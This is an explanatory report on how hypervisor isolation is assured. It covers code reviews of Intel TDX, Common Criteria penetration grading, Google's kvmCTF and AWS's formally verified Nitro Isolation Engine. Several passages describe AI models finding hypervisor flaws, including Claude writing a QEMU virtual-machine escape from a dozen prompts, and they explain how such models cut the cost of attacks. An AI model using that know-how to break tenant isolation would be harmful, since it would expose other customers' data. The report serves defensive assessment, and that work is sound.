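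Swidowski and colleagues also describe attacks that did not work, which is more informative than reporting only that a team found nothing, because readers can check the reasoning and see which assumptions it needs. In one, a malicious host would have the module encrypt a page of memory twice in the same way, then compare the results to learn whether the page had changed. A counter prevents this by making each encryption different. The counter could eventually wrap around to an old value, but the team estimated that this would take about 2,285 years without parallel processing, and the module permits only one thread to do the work.

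### Language models as reviewers

For the 2025 review, the Google team had the company's language model Gemini search the TDX module for one type of flaw, which arises because a processor often guesses the outcome of a check and runs ahead before the check finishes. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces in the cache may reveal data the check was meant to protect. Programmers can insert an instruction that makes the processor wait, but they first have to find each place that needs it.

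The team asked Gemini about each of 97 functions that a host or a virtual machine can trigger. The queries took about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports, which took the team about three days to sort. Almost half were duplicates. Many others were about loops that would be hard to exploit or memory that the supposed attacker could already read. Sixteen distinct places in the code remained. Intel had already protected nine of them, two would matter only on processors that behave differently, and five were new. These five account for three of the review's confirmed vulnerabilities, because some shared a cause.

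Only about one report in forty led to something new, but three days of sorting is little work for three vulnerabilities in code that several expert teams had read. Gemini also found nine places that Intel had already protected, which is encouraging because it shows that the model could recognize real cases. But the share it missed is unknown, because nobody knows how many such places the module contains.

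Gemini was less reliable on memory corruption, sometimes missing a bounds check directly before the line it flagged. The researchers suspected that a session tends to stick to its first answer, so they had fresh sessions check each report before a person did. They did not try to have the model confirm its findings by writing working attacks, which they expected to be difficult for the models of the time on TDX without extensive help.

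By April 2026, models could do more of this work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a new Anthropic model as strikingly capable at security tasks. One finding was a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the part of a hypervisor that runs a virtual machine and provides its devices. According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the flaw let a malicious virtual machine write outside the permitted bounds in the memory of the monitor's process on the host. The monitor was in production use, and the flaw had no patch at the time. For many of its unpatched findings, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that lets others confirm later that the company already had the details, so outsiders could not yet judge how serious those flaws were.

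The monitor had this flaw despite its memory-safe design. Memory-safe languages such as Rust stop most code from reading or writing outside its own data, but low-level software still needs a few operations that the language cannot check. Programmers mark these as "unsafe", and the flaw was in one of them. Reviewers can use the markings to decide where to look first, but memory-safe languages do not prevent other kinds of error. Only two of the ten flaws in TDX 1.0 involved memory safety, and Rust would probably have prevented two of the five that Google found in 2025. The worst of those five was a logical error about the order of commands.

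A second case involved QEMU, open-source software that provides virtual devices in many Linux-based clouds. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how the security company Calif gave Claude about a dozen short prompts. The model identified a flaw in a virtual graphics device and wrote a program that escaped from the virtual machine and ran code on the host. QEMU's developers had fixed the flaw in version 11.0.0, a week before Calif published, but had not added the fix to the older 10.x versions. Calif's first prompt told Claude to compare an old version of QEMU with the latest one, so the model may have worked backward from the public fix. Calif could not tell from the transcript whether it did so or found the flaw independently.

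The attack requires full control of the virtual machine and a host that runs QEMU's remote-display server, as many clouds do by default. A provider whose tenants have physical GPUs may not need the virtual graphics device, and could remove this route by leaving the device out. If the model did start from the fix, providers that patch slowly are at greater risk, because the fix would have shown an attacker where to look.

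### What a clean review is worth later

A clean review means that particular reviewers, with particular tools and limited time, found no flaws. How much this should reassure a buyer depends on how likely those reviewers were to find a flaw if one existed.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a hypervisor contains a certain serious flaw, and that a review would find it 60% of the time if it were there. After a clean review, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 50% to about 29%:

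0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

Now suppose that a language model finds similar flaws in products that had passed comparable reviews. The buyer might decide that the review had only a 20% chance of finding such a flaw. The same calculation then gives about a 44% chance that the hypervisor has one, so the clean review is very weak evidence of security. The hypervisor is no less secure than before, but the buyer has learned that the review was less likely to find flaws than it seemed.

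Some evidence supports a downgrade of this kind. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for years, as Artificial Intelligence Pulse reports. According to Anthropic, testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Another flaw, in KVM, went unnoticed for sixteen years. People publicize the striking finds, so these examples cannot show what fraction of flaws a typical past review missed. But they make it hard to treat a clean code review from 2022 as strong evidence that isolation will hold against an attacker with 2026 tools. The change in tools also affects how evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack.

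A model that is good at finding memory errors casts less doubt on NCC Group's conclusions, because memory errors have no bearing on whether AWS designed a login for its staff. But such a model might find a way around the design through the components that NCC Group did not examine.

Later changes to the code can also undermine a clean review. The faulty calculation in QEMU greatly underestimated how much memory extremely large images need. Before 2023, QEMU used the result only to track memory use, while a separate library allocated the memory and did its own checking. Then the developers changed QEMU to allocate the memory itself, using the faulty result, and the library stopped checking. A reviewer in 2022 could reasonably have called the calculation harmless, but after the change the function needed another review, even though its own code was the same.

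Developers can also use the new tools. If a first pass over a module takes hours of computing and a few days of sorting the findings, a vendor can realistically repeat it for each release. A buyer could reasonably ask when the last review was, which version it covered, and what tools the reviewers had.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of flaws in code if two reviewers examine the code separately.

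Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, and 4 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 12, or one-third. If the second reviewer also found one-third of all the flaws, the 10 must be one-third of the total, so there are 30:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 12 unfound.

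The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 3 flaws in common it would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost certainly wrong for software, and it usually makes the estimate too low.

Suppose the code contains 50 flaws. For each of 30 flaws, the first reviewer has a 40% chance of finding it and the second has a one-in-three chance. The other 20 are so subtle that neither reviewer has a realistic chance of finding them. On average, the reviewers will find 12 and 10 flaws, with 4 in common, as before. The formula still gives an estimate of 30, but 32 flaws remain unfound instead of 12. The subtle flaws do not affect the estimate because neither reviewer finds any of them.

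The same bias appears when hard flaws are merely unlikely to turn up. Take 20 easy flaws that each reviewer finds half the time, and 100 hard ones that each finds 5% of the time. Each reviewer finds 15 on average, and they have about 5.25 in common, mostly easy ones. The estimate comes out at about 43, although the true number is 120. In general, if the reviewers' chances of finding a given flaw are p and q, and the code contains N flaws, the estimate will be close to

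N × (average of p) × (average of q) / (average of pq)

When the flaws that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other, the average of pq is larger than the product of the two averages, and the estimate falls below N. If instead one reviewer specializes in memory errors and the other in access rules, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be above N.

The published TDX reviews cannot supply such an estimate, because Intel had fixed the flaws from the Microsoft review before Google started its 2025 review, so Google could not find them again. To get an estimate, a laboratory would have to give two teams the same version and keep their results apart until both had finished. Separation also matters in the QEMU case, where Claude found a flaw that somebody else had already reported. The match would count as an overlap if Claude found the flaw independently, but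 if it worked from the published fix, the match is no evidence of how many flaws are left.

Repeated runs of one language model are cheap but have a similar problem. They probably tend to miss the same flaws, so a large overlap in their findings could make the code look almost free of flaws. Pairing a model with a human expert would probably give a better estimate, because the two are more likely to miss different flaws, but the estimate would still leave out flaws that are too hard for both to find.

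## How penetration testing is graded

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a product and then attack it to find out which ones they can exploit. Common Criteria evaluators do both in one activity, the vulnerability analysis. The AVA_VAN grade, from 1 to 5, determines how thoroughly they search and how capable an attacker the product must resist. For tenant A, worried about a deliberate attack by tenant B, this grade is often the most useful number in a certificate.

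The table summarizes Common Criteria's description of the grades in *CEM:2022* (2022), the edition of the Common Evaluation Methodology that accompanies CC:2022. The third column shows what design information evaluators have at the lowest EAL that includes each grade.

| Grade | How evaluators search | Design information | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public bulletins and security mailing lists | Basic interface description and user guidance (EAL1) | Basic |
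| AVA_VAN.2 | Adds an unstructured analysis of the design | Adds a basic design and security architecture (EAL2) | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Adds academic research and a closer look at parts that raised concern | Adds a modular design and source code (EAL4) | Enhanced-basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Structured search of all the design evidence, planned in advance | Adds semi-formal design descriptions (EAL5) | Moderate |
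| AVA_VAN.5 | As AVA_VAN.4 | Adds a formal model of selected policies (EAL6) | High |

The difference in what evaluators must read matters for shared hardware because researchers often publish new attacks on processors at academic conferences. Under the first two grades, evaluators do not have to know about particular conference papers. The evaluators of Nutanix's and Red Hat's products worked at AVA_VAN.2, so they could have followed the rules and still missed a published attack.

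Certificates under NIAP's 2026 virtualization profile have no EAL, so a buyer has to look up the grade in the profile's section on vulnerability assessment.

### What the evaluators look for

The methodology lists five kinds of weakness, and the example server could have any of them. Bypassing means getting around a protection, as when B reads data that A left in a GPU because nobody reset it. It includes calling functions in an unexpected order, which is how the worst flaw Google found in its 2025 review of Intel TDX worked. Tampering means interfering with the protection itself, perhaps by sending malformed packets to Fabric Manager. In a direct attack, B might guess an administrator's password. Monitoring includes side channels. Misuse covers settings and instructions that make mistakes likely, such as a guide that leads an operator to think a switch partition is active when it is not.

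Evaluators also follow up "areas of concern", parts of the product that look suspicious although nobody yet knows how to attack them. One example is an interface that is much more complicated than it needs to be. At AVA_VAN.3, evaluators choose where to search largely based on these concerns. At the two highest grades, they must first write down which evidence they will examine and what they will look for, such as how each interface handles malformed input. A planned search is less likely to miss a flaw in a part of the design that doesn't look suspicious.

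The analysis has limits at every grade. It excludes weaknesses in encryption algorithms themselves. Covert channels let programs pass information in ways the designers did not intend. Finding them generally takes specialized techniques, and evaluators have to ask the certification body how to apply those techniques.

### Scoring an attack

When evaluators find a way to break a claim, they calculate its "attack potential", a score for how much an attacker would need in order to succeed. They add up points for five factors.

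| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, so the attack is impossible |
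| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted knowledge is information the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge is information that only a few individuals have. An easy window of opportunity requires less than a day's access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and a difficult one requires at least a month's access or at least a hundred copies. Specialized equipment includes hundreds of linked PCs or an extensive attack program. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive or under controlled distribution.

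The total determines which grades the product can still meet.

| Score of a successful attack | Attacker required | Grades the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | All five |

So a product can pass even if the evaluators know of an attack that works, as long as the attack scores high enough. The methodology's term for the weakness behind such an attack is "residual vulnerability". Most developers would presumably want to fix it anyway, but they do not have to fix it to get the grade.

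A single successful attack below the threshold is enough to fail the evaluation. The evaluators start with a calculation on paper and test the attack if they need to confirm it. They often estimate what the full attack would take without carrying it out. They also have to consider combinations of weaknesses, because one can make another easier to exploit.

The scores are fairly rough. Common Criteria acknowledges that nobody has proved the values mathematically and that some products may need different ones. Even the score in its own example is hard to reproduce. In the example, an outsider guesses a four-digit pass number at an unguarded terminal, which takes about 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack 1 point, but a literal reading of the table gives 5, because the attack takes more than a day (1 point) and needs more than a day's access (4 points). Both scores fall in the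 lowest band, but a similar discrepancy near a threshold could decide whether a product passes.

The rules also change, and Common Criteria makes the latest corrections to the methodology mandatory. In October 2025, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) devoted more than a hundred pages to these corrections. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the equivalent international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, in May 2026. The calculations below use the 2022 values.

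### An invented attack on the example server

Suppose the hypervisor on the example server is open source and has the overflow flaw imagined earlier, in a hypercall that takes a memory address and a length. An expert working for tenant B spends six weeks on B's own test machine, finding that the flaw exposes some of tenant A's memory and writing a large program to exploit it. The attack then takes a few hours on the shared server.

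Six weeks falls within two months, which scores 7 points. The expert adds 6, the attack program 4 and the few hours of access 1. Knowledge of the product adds nothing because anyone can read the source code. The total is 18, so an attacker with moderate attack potential could succeed. The hypervisor would fail AVA_VAN.4 but could still meet AVA_VAN.3, the grade in the EAL4 package.

Suppose the same flaw is in a closed-source hypervisor, and finding it requires design documents that only certain teams at the developer can see. The need for this sensitive knowledge adds 7 points and brings the total to 25, which is enough for the hypervisor to meet all five grades. Secrecy makes the attack harder only until the documents leak or someone finds the flaw without them. Evaluators are supposed to use the lowest-scoring combination of factors, so they should not give these points if a skilled attacker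 could recover the information by studying the program.

### The same attack with an AI model

Suppose a publicly available language model helps B find the overflow in the open-source hypervisor and write the program in five days. The person directing the model is proficient in hypervisor security but not an expert. Only the first two scores change.

| Factor | Expert alone | Proficient person with a model |
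|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 9 |

At 9 points, the attack is within reach of a basic attacker, so the hypervisor fails every grade. These inputs are invented, and small changes to them can change the result. If the work took ten days instead of five, the total would be 10 and the hypervisor could still meet the two lowest grades.

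The model also counts as equipment. A model that anyone can rent is probably standard equipment, but a developer may offer its most capable model only to selected organizations. An evaluator could reasonably treat that model as bespoke, which would raise the total to 12. If the developer later released the model to everyone, the total would fall back to 9, and the hypervisor would no longer meet any grade even though its code had not changed.

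AI could have a sharper effect on the window of opportunity. Suppose an attack requires tenant B to share a server with tenant A for ten days, but A's jobs never last more than three. Evaluators would rate the window as "none" and treat the attack as impossible, however capable the attacker. If an AI model cut the required time to two days, the attack would become possible, and its score might be low.

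Schemes may not need a new formula to deal with this. The methodology already allows for freely distributed tools that let people with little expertise carry out an attack, and evaluators can score a language model in the same way. Keeping the inputs current is harder, because an evaluator has to judge what a proficient person could do with the models available that month, and the certificate may remain in use for years. Evidence about individual factors is also patchy. Calif's escape from a virtual machine with about a dozen short prompts to Claude is a reason to lower the time score, but Calif is a security company, so the escape is weaker evidence of what a non-expert could do.

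*Common Criteria in 2026*, from the commercial testing company QIMA, asks whether the evaluation process has kept pace with current threats, and argues that attack potential analysis takes today's attackers into account. That may be true on the day of the evaluation, but the result stays the same when attackers later get better tools.

Official bodies have adapted attack ratings to particular technologies before. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, is a guide to scoring attacks on one type of product. According to CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, ISO has a project on applying attack potential to deep-learning technology. The project's title suggests that it covers attacks on AI products rather than attacks that people carry out with AI. A certification body could publish similar guidance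 for hypervisors, with examples of how much credit to give an attacker for using a current AI model.

### Android's pKVM at the highest grade

Google has taken Protected KVM (pKVM), the hypervisor behind Android's virtualization framework, through testing at AVA_VAN.5. pKVM isolates sensitive workloads on a phone, such as biometric authentication, financial applications and AI models. On August 12, 2025, Google announced in *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* (2025) that pKVM had achieved level 5 under SESIP, the Common Criteria-based scheme for connected devices.

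SESIP has five levels, starting with self-assessment at level 1, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance*. Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5. The testing company DEKRA evaluated pKVM, and the certification body TrustCB issued the certificate on July 30, 2025. TrustCB's *SESIP certificates* identifies the product as "pKVM Hypervisor Version 14-6.1". It is the only product listed at level 5. Most of the others are chips at levels 1 to 3.

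The evaluation covered only software, according to DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025). DEKRA's staff first worked with Google to identify the main security requirements and set the scope. They then analyzed the software at the operating system kernel level, using tools they built themselves. TrustCB's entry does not name a phone or processor, so the claim probably rests on assumptions about the hardware and firmware, which the security target would have to spell out. A phone maker that wants to rely on the certificate needs to check that its own hardware meets those assumptions.

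Google describes the level as resistance to highly skilled and well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. Anyone can read pKVM's source code, so knowledge of it would usually earn no points in the points table. An attacker can also buy a phone and work on it indefinitely with ordinary tools, so access and equipment earn no points either. An expert who broke pKVM this way after more than six months would score 19 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 25. Under the general table, such an attack would not prevent pKVM from meeting AVA_VAN.5. If the expert needed only five and a half months, the total would be 23 and pKVM would fail.

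This is still a demanding standard, and an attack that takes seven months is much harder than one that takes a week. But some potential attackers of an AI cloud could pay an expert for more than seven months to steal a valuable model. If AI cut the work to one month for a proficient person, the score would fall from 25 to 7.

### Why the result does not carry over to a GPU server

The example server runs different software from a phone, on a different kind of machine. Many servers use KVM too, but that does not make their hypervisor the same product. Much of the KVM code on an Intel or AMD server is specific to those processors, and phones generally have Arm processors. NecoFuzz found its two KVM flaws in code for nested virtualization on Intel or AMD servers, and an evaluation of a phone hypervisor would not have covered that code.

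The server also has far more to protect, including the GPUs, the IOMMU settings and the service VM. The phone has no NVSwitches to test, so even a perfect result for pKVM would not show whether B can send a harmful packet to Fabric Manager.

Attackers also start with different levels of access. Someone attacking a phone may have to steal it or get a malicious application onto it, whereas Tenant B rents half the server and legitimately controls everything inside one of the server's virtual machines. If an attempt fails, B can rent again under another name. An evaluator might therefore give the same technique fewer points for access on a cloud server than on a phone.

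NIAP's virtualization profile does not cover virtualization on mobile devices, and it treats hardware differences as significant even among servers. The prescribed tests must be run on every platform for which the vendor claims compliance, unless the vendor shows under the profile's guidelines that the platforms are equivalent. A vendor would find it very difficult to show that a phone and an eight-GPU server are equivalent.

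The pKVM evaluation shows that testing a hypervisor at the highest grade is feasible. Google plans to require Android device makers to use isolation of the same level for various security operations. A cloud customer with enough buying power could make a similar demand, but someone would then have to evaluate the provider's own hypervisor, GPUs and switches.

### Paying strangers to attack KVM

Since June 27, 2024, Google has also invited outsiders to attack KVM on a server, through a contest called kvmCTF. "CTF" stands for capture the flag, where the flag is a secret value that proves an attack worked. Dark Reading's *Google Opens 250K Bug Bounty Contest for VM Hypervisor* notes that Google has a direct interest in the result because it uses KVM in both Android and Google Cloud.

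Participants reserve a time slot and log in to a virtual machine on a physical server that Google has set aside in an isolated environment. From there they try to attack the host, much as tenant B would. They must use a previously unknown flaw in KVM. Flaws in QEMU do not count, so Calif's escape would have earned nothing. The rules also exclude hardware flaws, such as those in the processor or memory, and attacks that start from the host.

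Google (2024) offers $250,000 for a full escape from the virtual machine. Writing to any memory address earns $100,000, and reading from any address earns $50,000. If the attacker can reach only addresses relative to a certain point in memory, the reward is $50,000 for writing and $10,000 for reading. Disrupting the host earns $20,000. For some categories, participants can use a host with KASAN, a tool that detects illegal memory accesses in the kernel. They can earn a flag there by triggering a KASAN violation, without developing a flaw into a complete attack.

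The rewards do not always match the harm to a tenant. A relative memory read earns the least, but on a shared server the memory within reach could hold another customer's data or encryption keys. Google decides each reward case by case, so the published amounts are only a guide.

At least one publicly known KVM flaw is linked to a kvmCTF entry. The absence of a public success would be weak evidence of security. Techzine reports that Google publishes the details of a flaw only after patching it, so a successful attack can stay secret for some time. There is also no public count of the people who tried and gave up, or of the hours they spent.

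An unclaimed reward is better evidence of security when attacks are cheap. Suppose an expert's time costs $20,000 a month and a serious attempt at a full escape takes six months, or $120,000. Entering the contest for the money makes sense only if the expert thinks the chance of winning $250,000 is at least 48%. Many capable people would stay away even if they thought KVM probably had a flaw. If a language model reduced the cost of an attempt to $10,000, a 4% chance would be enough. More people would try, so an unclaimed reward would be stronger evidence that KVM is secure. The calculation leaves out those who attack for prestige and those who could sell the flaw elsewhere for more.

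Unlike the contest's entrants, a laboratory's evaluators have to examine the whole claim, they may see confidential design documents, and the certification body checks their work. But they are a small team with a fixed budget, while a contest can attract someone with an unusual skill that the laboratory lacks. A provider could use both, and could widen the contest to include the GPUs, switches and management software.

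### What an unsuccessful attack shows

An unsuccessful attack is evidence only about flaws the attackers could have found with their time, skill and access. A team that never attacked the switches has learned nothing about them, however long it worked. For the parts it did attack, a simple model gives a rough idea of how much the time matters.

Suppose a flaw, if it exists, takes a skilled team an average of one year to find, and the team has the same chance of finding it in each month of searching. The chance of missing it for t years is then e⁻ᵗ, so a team that works for three months has a 78% chance of missing it. If a buyer initially put the chance that the hypervisor had the flaw at 50%, the team's failure to find it should lower that estimate only to about 44%. Three years of failure would lower it to about 5%.

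A real attacker may have much more time than the laboratory. An equally skilled attacker who starts after the laboratory's three months and works for two and a half years has about a 92% chance of finding the flaw, if it exists. Given the 44% chance that it exists, the attacker has roughly a 40% chance of success against a product that has just passed its penetration test.

A language model that made the work ten times as fast would give the attacker the same chance in three months. If the laboratory had also used the model for its own three months and found nothing, the chance that the flaw exists would have fallen to about 8%, and an attacker starting with the same model would be correspondingly less likely to find it.

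## What a mathematical proof of isolation covers

Tests and attacks only sample what a hypervisor can do, so a more capable attacker may find a flaw that they missed. A mathematical proof can cover every input. If someone proves that no request from tenant B can expose tenant A's memory, even a much better attacker gains nothing by trying more of the requests that the proof covers. The attacker has to look for a weakness outside the proof, such as a function that nobody verified or a fault in the processor.

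In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of the machine, including the contents of its memory and registers and the effect of each operation. They state the property they want in the same mathematical language, then prove that the code has this property in every state the model allows.

### From one bad input to every input

The overflow flaw imagined earlier shows how a proof differs from a test. Tenant B's memory runs from address 0 to address E, and a hypercall takes an address a and a length n. The hypervisor must reject any range that extends past E, so a programmer writes the check as a + n ≤ E. But the processor stores addresses and lengths as 64-bit numbers, and a sum of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps around, starting again from 0. If a is 2⁶⁴ − 4,096 and n is 8,192, the computed sum is 4,096, and the hypervisor accepts a range that starts far outside B's memory.

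There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, so testers cannot try them all. A verifier treats a and n as unknowns and works out that the computed sum equals the true one only when a + n is less than 2⁶⁴. B chooses both numbers, so nothing guarantees that the sum stays below this limit, and the proof fails at the point where the code is wrong.

The programmer can repair the check by requiring n ≤ E and a ≤ E − n. The subtraction cannot wrap around because n is at most E, and the two conditions ensure that the true sum is also at most E. This argument covers all 2¹²⁸ pairs. In program verification, the least restrictive condition that makes an operation safe is called its "weakest precondition". Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates the idea with a similar addition.

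A hypervisor also has to handle requests in any order for months at a time. To cover every sequence, verifiers prove that the machine starts in a safe state and that each operation, if it begins in a safe state, also ends in one. No sequence of operations, however long, can then reach an unsafe state.

Proofs about real software are too long to check reliably by hand, so verifiers use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that in a typical proof assistant only a limited part of the code, the kernel, can create a theorem. A bug outside the kernel may make a proof harder to find, but it should not make the assistant accept an invalid one.

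### Noninterference as a formula

Checking each request separately is not enough, because a series of individually reasonable operations can still leak data. Verifiers therefore aim for noninterference, the property that what B does or holds makes no difference to what A can observe. Write s ≈ t when the states s and t look the same to tenant A, and write step(s, e) for the state that follows s after an event e. Noninterference then requires that

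if s ≈ t, then step(s, e) ≈ step(t, e)

for every pair of states and every event, whoever causes it. Suppose s and t differ only in B's secret data. They look the same to A at the start, and they still look the same after one event, two events or a million. A therefore cannot work out which secret B holds.

Real systems have to disclose some information. If B sends A a message over a permitted network, A will learn what the message says. Let d(s, e) stand for everything that the rules allow A to learn from event e in state s. The formula becomes

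if s ≈ t and d(s, e) = d(t, e), then step(s, e) ≈ step(t, e)

The guarantee gets weaker as d includes more. If d included all of B's memory, a hypervisor that gave all of it to A would still satisfy the formula. Anyone relying on such a theorem should check what counts as a permitted disclosure.

Noninterference also rules out leaks that don't involve copying the secret. Amazon Science describes two machines whose public registers match but whose private registers differ. A program tests the private register and, depending on the result, sets the public register to 1. The public registers now differ, so an observer can deduce something about the private values.

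### A page of memory changes hands

In a simple example, a machine has one page of memory, which holds a single number and belongs to either tenant A or tenant B. A can see whether it owns the page, but can read the number only if it does. At the start, B owns the page. The table tracks two starting states that differ only in B's number.

| Moment | State s | State t | Same to A? |
|---|---|---|---|
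| Before the page changes hands | B owns the page, which holds 5 | B owns the page, which holds 9 | Yes |
| After the hypervisor gives it to A without clearing it | A owns the page, which holds 5 | A owns the page, which holds 9 | No |
| After the hypervisor clears it and gives it to A | A owns the page, which holds 0 | A owns the page, which holds 0 | Yes |

Clearing makes the property hold for this event whatever the two numbers are; without it, 5 and 9 are a counterexample. A full proof must also cover the other events. When B writes to its own page, A sees no change. When A writes a number to its own page, the result is the same in both states. When either tenant tries to write to a page it does not own, the hypervisor blocks it.

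A proof would also expose code that skips some pages, which NIAP's documentation check would miss. The claim covers every page, so the verifier could not prove it for a page the code skips.

The repaired model is still too simple because it treats the transfer as a single step. On a real server, clearing a page takes time, and other processor cores keep working meanwhile. If the hypervisor gives A the page before clearing it, A may read the number in between. If the hypervisor clears the page while B still owns it, B may write the number back before the transfer. A safe procedure takes the page away from B, clears it, and only then gives it to A. All three procedures are the same in the single-step model, so verifiers also have to show that the real code behaves as if the transfer happened all at once.

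### Why AWS moved isolation out of its hypervisor

The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine applies these ideas to a commercial cloud. AWS announced it in December 2025 and released it in 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor.

Since 2017, AWS had relied on the Nitro Hypervisor to separate virtual machines. The hypervisor also contains business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features, and its designers did not plan for verification. AWS therefore moved the isolation logic into a small new component, following the idea of a separation kernel, a term John Rushby coined in 1981. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, what resources they get and when they run. But it can no longer access their contents directly, and the new component checks every request that would affect them.

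This limits the damage from a flaw in the larger program. An attacker who takes over one of the hypervisor's device drivers would still have to get past the engine to read A's memory. But the attacker might be able to stop A's virtual machine from running, because the hypervisor still handles scheduling. AWS's list of proved properties includes confidentiality and integrity, but not a guaranteed share of processor time.

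*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) identifies the "Stage Two" translation tables as the main hardware feature that the engine controls. When a program in A's virtual machine uses an address, the processor first translates it, using a table from A's operating system, into what that system treats as a physical address. The processor then translates the result again, using a second table that A cannot change. If no entry in the second table leads to B's pages, no address that A's software uses can reach them. In the toy example, giving the page to A would mean adding an entry to this second table. The engine also controls access to processor registers and input/output devices, according to the company's release post, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi).

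### From Rust code to a theorem

AWS engineers wrote the engine in a subset of the Rust programming language called μRust ("micro Rust"). It leaves out advanced features that are convenient for programmers but make code harder to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which function to call only while it is running. The team then defined the meaning of μRust in higher-order logic, the mathematical language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. This turned the engine's functions into mathematical objects that the team could prove theorems about.

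Each function has a contract that describes the state before and after it runs. For example, one contract covers a virtual processor that requests to be turned on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else unchanged. Leaving everything else unchanged matters to other tenants because a function could return the correct code and still corrupt their memory.

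The contracts use separation logic, which is designed for programs that manipulate memory directly. It lets a verifier describe the part of memory that a function uses and conclude that the rest stays the same. A function fails its contract if it loops forever, crashes or writes outside the bounds of an array. One of the Xen flaws that NecoFuzz found made the whole host stop responding. A proof of this kind could rule out a similar flaw if the processor model included its cause.

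To prove confidentiality, the team wrote a simpler description of the engine in which each hypercall is a single step, much like the page transfer in the toy model. They linked it to the detailed contracts by refinement, a method that shows the detailed version does only what the simpler one allows.

The engine also needs locks, which stop two cores from changing the same data at once. Mulligan reports that AWS used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the locks and similar mechanisms work. Verus automatically checks code against a mathematical specification (Parno, 2026, *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*). Using several tools is sensible, but a reviewer would want to confirm that the Isabelle proofs' assumptions about locks match what AWS proved with Iris and Verus.

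AWS groups the results into four properties: confidentiality and integrity, functional correctness, the absence of runtime errors, and memory safety. Confidentiality and integrity mean that nobody without authorization can read or change a virtual machine's private data. Amazon Science gives a toy example of confidentiality, in which the engine always clears a virtual machine's memory before reusing it. The verified integrity theorem shows that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unaffected. Functional correctness means that the code does what its specification requires.

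### 330,000 lines, and the operations they cover

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk. These counts do not measure how much of the engine is verified, because many of the lines describe the Graviton5 processor, the code and the security properties rather than prove anything about them.

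Isabelle can check the proofs without human help. According to Amazon Science, it processed a version with about 250,000 lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. But people must still judge whether a specification describes the real processor and whether a security property is the one that customers need.

AWS has described the scope of the proofs in different ways.

| Account | Operations covered |
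|---|---|
| Mulligan, December 2025 | "All operations", including creating virtual machines, mapping memory and handling aborts |
| Saidi, at the 2026 release | Hypercalls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine |
| Chong and colleagues, 2026 talk | Hypercalls for core management of virtual machines, power management and various utilities, plus some abort handling |

An abort occurs when the processor cannot complete an instruction or a memory access, for example because the translation table has no entry for the address. The engine's code then determines what happens next, so abort handling is directly relevant to isolation. Mulligan lists abort handling without qualification, but according to the later abstract, the proofs cover only a subset of it.

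The abstract also uses the phrase "all operations" shortly before giving its narrower list. The phrase may refer to every operation in the formal model rather than everything the engine can do. A buyer should rely on the narrower list, which is more specific and allows for work AWS has not finished.

That remaining work includes the management of PCI devices. A data-center GPU normally connects to its server as a PCI device, so even if AWS used the engine on a GPU server, the code that assigns the GPU to a tenant would apparently be outside the proofs until AWS extended them. The team also plans to cover the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to virtual machines.

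AWS's presentations to customers make broader claims. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists "no unauthorized information flow between VMs" among the claims, without mentioning that the proofs cover only some operations. The slides also describe the engine's whitepaper as covering isolation across all AWS workloads, although the engine runs only on Graviton5 servers.

### No GPU instance at the release

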